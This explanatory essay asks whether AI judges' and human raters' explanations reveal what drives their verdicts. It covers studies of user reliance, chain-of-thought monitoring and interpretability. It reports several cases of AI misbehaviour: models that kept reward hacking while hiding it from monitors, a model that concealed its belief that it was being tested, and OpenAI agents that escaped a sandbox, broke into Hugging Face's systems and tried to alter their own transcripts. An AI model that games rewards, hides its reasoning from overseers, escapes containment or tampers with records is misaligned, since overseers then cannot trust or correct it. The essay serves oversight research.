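The participants were also poor judges of which explanations showed how the model had worked. They said that 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, although a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written those arguments afterwards. They said the same of only 56.5 per cent of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had produced. They accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers when they found that reasoning helpful and 35.6 per cent when they didn't, but they were right less often when they found it helpful (55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent). An overseer who chose the judge whose rationales readers found most helpful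 would be selecting for plausibility.

Explanations have helped other readers much more. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. AI explanations raised people's agreement with correct predictions from 62.5 to 89.2 per cent, and how often they answered correctly when the AI was wrong from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5 to 72.5 per cent. These figures imply that the AI was right 60 per cent of the time, so always following it would have been more accurate than people were without explanations, but less accurate than they were with them.

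The difference may arise because an LSAT question usually contains everything readers need to check an argument about it, while a physics problem requires knowledge that Palod's participants did not yet have. But the two studies also used different participants and explanations, and even the LSAT group failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested readers by planting errors in chains of reasoning. People who noticed an error reported much less trust in the model, while those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as people who read sound reasoning did. Readers can therefore respond sensibly to faults they notice. But if a judge chooses a story because of its date and then praises the prose, its explanation contains no faulty step for them to notice.

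Palod and his co-authors report that Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), found that explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, while sources and inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. An overseer can look for inconsistencies by having a judge compare the same two answers in both orders and showing the reader both rationales.

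None of these experiments asked people to assess a verdict about quality, which would probably be harder than assessing an exam answer.

### When explanations become a training target

If a developer penalises a judge for saying that it took a shortcut, the judge may stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them. Google saw this happen by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty meant for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, also reached the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

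Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures on hacking during training from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent over the course of training, but features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

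If the 26 per cent increase is a fair guide to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61 per cent fall therefore mostly reflects less talk about hacking rather than fewer admitted hacks. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have thought the behaviour had improved greatly when it had become worse.

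The penalty is the likely cause, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google hid the model's thoughts. Still, this was one small run, and the figures depend on how well Google could recognise hacks and mentions of them.

OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* used GPT-4o to catch reward hacking on programming tasks by reading the reasoning of stronger models. Adding the monitor's score to the training reward produced more capable and better-behaved models under light optimization pressure. Under heavy pressure, the models learned to hide their intentions and kept hacking.

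A developer could accidentally put a judge under similar pressure. If reviewers give low marks to any rationale that mentions length or an author's name, the easiest way for the judge to get better marks is to leave those words out. When training self-reports, Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each explanation with a measured effect, so that leaving out a cue that mattered counted as an error.

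### Raters who have to justify their scores

Human raters also learn which reasons their supervisors accept. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed experiments in which people expected to have to justify their judgments to others. This made them think more carefully and self-critically mainly when they learned of it before forming an opinion and did not know the audience's views. People who knew those views tended to move towards them, and people who had already committed themselves tended to defend what they had done. A supervisor who wants raters to think harder should therefore tell them beforehand that they will have to explain their scores, and should not reveal which answer she prefers.

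Professional judges may give reasons that fit what their audience expects. *Judge AI* (2026) discusses an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which 31 judges decided whether to uphold a conviction and then explained their decision in a short paragraph. In one version of the case, sympathy for the defendant favoured reversing the conviction and precedent favoured upholding it. Sympathy seemed to influence the judges' decisions, but they avoided mentioning it, which made their rulings look as if they had simply applied the law. In three cases, a judge reversed the conviction but gave reasons that pointed to upholding it.

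The judges left sympathy out of their reasons much as the model left hacking out of its reasoning, but the evidence about why they did so is weaker. Google could compare runs with and without pressure on the reasoning. Spamann and Klöhn asked their participants to give reasons, so the results don't show whether the judges would have been more candid, or less swayed by sympathy, if nobody had required them to. The judges may have concealed the influence, followed the convention that rulings cite law, or failed to notice it. To measure how accountability affects raters, researchers could require justifications from a random half of them, then compare the two halves on both the weights fitted to their scores and the weights they report in an anonymous survey. Having to justify scores might also change the scores, for example by leading raters to favour qualities that are easy to defend, such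 as the number of facts, over style.

### Four courses open to an overseer

| Course | Main cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the stated rule | Almost nothing at first | Cues that the evaluator uses but does not state |
| Change cues and compare verdicts | Hundreds of extra verdicts for each cue | Cues that nobody thought to vary |
| Fix the weights outside the evaluator | A separate score for every criterion, and a decision about the weights | Bias within each score |
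| Train and check self-reports | Access to the model and measurements of its behaviour | Behaviour unlike the examples in training |

Accepting the stated rule makes sense when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. In other cases, having written the rule is not enough reason for an overseer to accept it, because evaluators don't always follow the rules they are given. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which judges moved towards earlier scores they were shown, even when told to disregard them. It also cites research in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer, so an overseer can't assume that every misleading signal will sway a judge.

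Changing cues gives the best evidence about an influence that the overseer already suspects, and it often points to a remedy, such as hiding a label. The number of comparisons needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that in every 100 comparisons a cue changes 5 verdicts in its favour, and chance changes another 4, two in each direction. An overseer would need about 280 comparisons for a four in five chance of detecting the effect with McNemar's test. Testing 30 cues would take 280 verdicts on the original comparisons and 8,400 on altered versions. Even if none of the cues mattered, the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce one or two false alarms on average, so the overseer would have to repeat any test that gave a positive result. Testing every pair of cues for joint effects would add 435 combinations.

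An AI judge can quickly evaluate two versions of an answer that differ in one cue. Human raters get tired and remember answers they have seen, so an overseer usually has to show the two versions to different people and measure only an average effect. Some cues are hard to change alone. Shortening an answer without removing any content may make it clearer, and a judge that then prefers it may be responding to the clarity rather than the length.

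Fixing the weights outside the evaluator makes individual verdicts easier to contest. Suppose an essay falls 0.5 points short of a pass and accuracy has a weight of 0.3. Raising the accuracy score by one point adds only 0.3 to the total, so the essay still fails, but raising it by two points adds 0.6, and the essay passes. The student can therefore see whether a challenge is worth making. However, fixed weights are rigid, and an able judge may do worse with them than when it decides for itself, as Cao and colleagues found on JudgeBench.

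Training a model to report how cues affect its verdicts requires some of the same work as changing the cues, because developers need to know those effects before they can reward the model for describing them. The training is worthwhile only if the model can then report influences that nobody measured. An overseer should test this on cues left out of the training and repeat the test after every update. A customer who rents a judge from another company usually can't do this training. The nearest equivalent for human raters is to show them the weights fitted to their own scores, which brought two clinicians closer to agreement than discussion did.

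The choice between these courses depends on what the overseer wants to know. An overseer seldom needs to predict an AI judge's next verdicts from its explanations, because running the judge on a sample of new cases is cheap and more reliable. Predictions from stated rules are more valuable with human experts, whose time is expensive. The people choosing homes showed that stated rules can be accurate when the attributes are clearly labelled. To confirm that a cue has a hidden influence, the overseer still has to change the cue and check whether the verdicts change.

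### Translating internal activity into text

Developers can also look inside a model, which may reveal considerations that it never writes down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. The tool uses two more copies of the model, one that turns an activation into a written description and one that tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, which favors descriptions that contain useful information.

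In a pre-release check of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. A tool like this might show that an author's name was prominent in a judge's activity while the judge wrote about clarity and style.

Such a reading would not show that the name changed the verdict, because a model can represent a name without using it. Someone would still have to change the name and run the comparison again. The descriptions can also be wrong, because training rewards them for helping to rebuild the activation and does not explicitly reward accuracy. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which most of a commercial judge's customers don't have.

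*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic still gives this work priority. Lindsey's team shares OpenAI's concern that written reasoning will reveal less as models improve, and it found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs monitors on models in use, built on tools that translate the models' internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. For now, an overseer can use them as another source of suspicions to test.

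### Why explanations are still worth reading

Ordinary explanations can also suggest cues to test, with much less effort. Suppose a date influences a judge's decisions, and the judge mentions it in 5 per cent of its explanations. A single explanation probably won't mention the date, but the chance that at least one of 60 independent explanations will is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. The overseer can then swap the dates to find out whether they matter. This doesn't work if the judge never mentions the cue, as Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the dates on the stories. An overseer who already has reason to test a cue should therefore test it even if no explanation mentions it.

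Explanations can also reveal things that no test was designed to find. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts how investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reconstructed the events, largely from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of their written reasoning. OpenAI had a system for monitoring such reasoning but was not running it on these agents. The company estimates that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

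These agents were test-takers, not evaluators, and their transcripts were not entirely trustworthy. The agents had looked for ways to fake, edit or delete them because they wrongly believed a scorer would read them. METR found successful small-scale alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out better ones it had missed. Even so, investigators learned most of what they knew about why the agents had acted as they did from the written reasoning.
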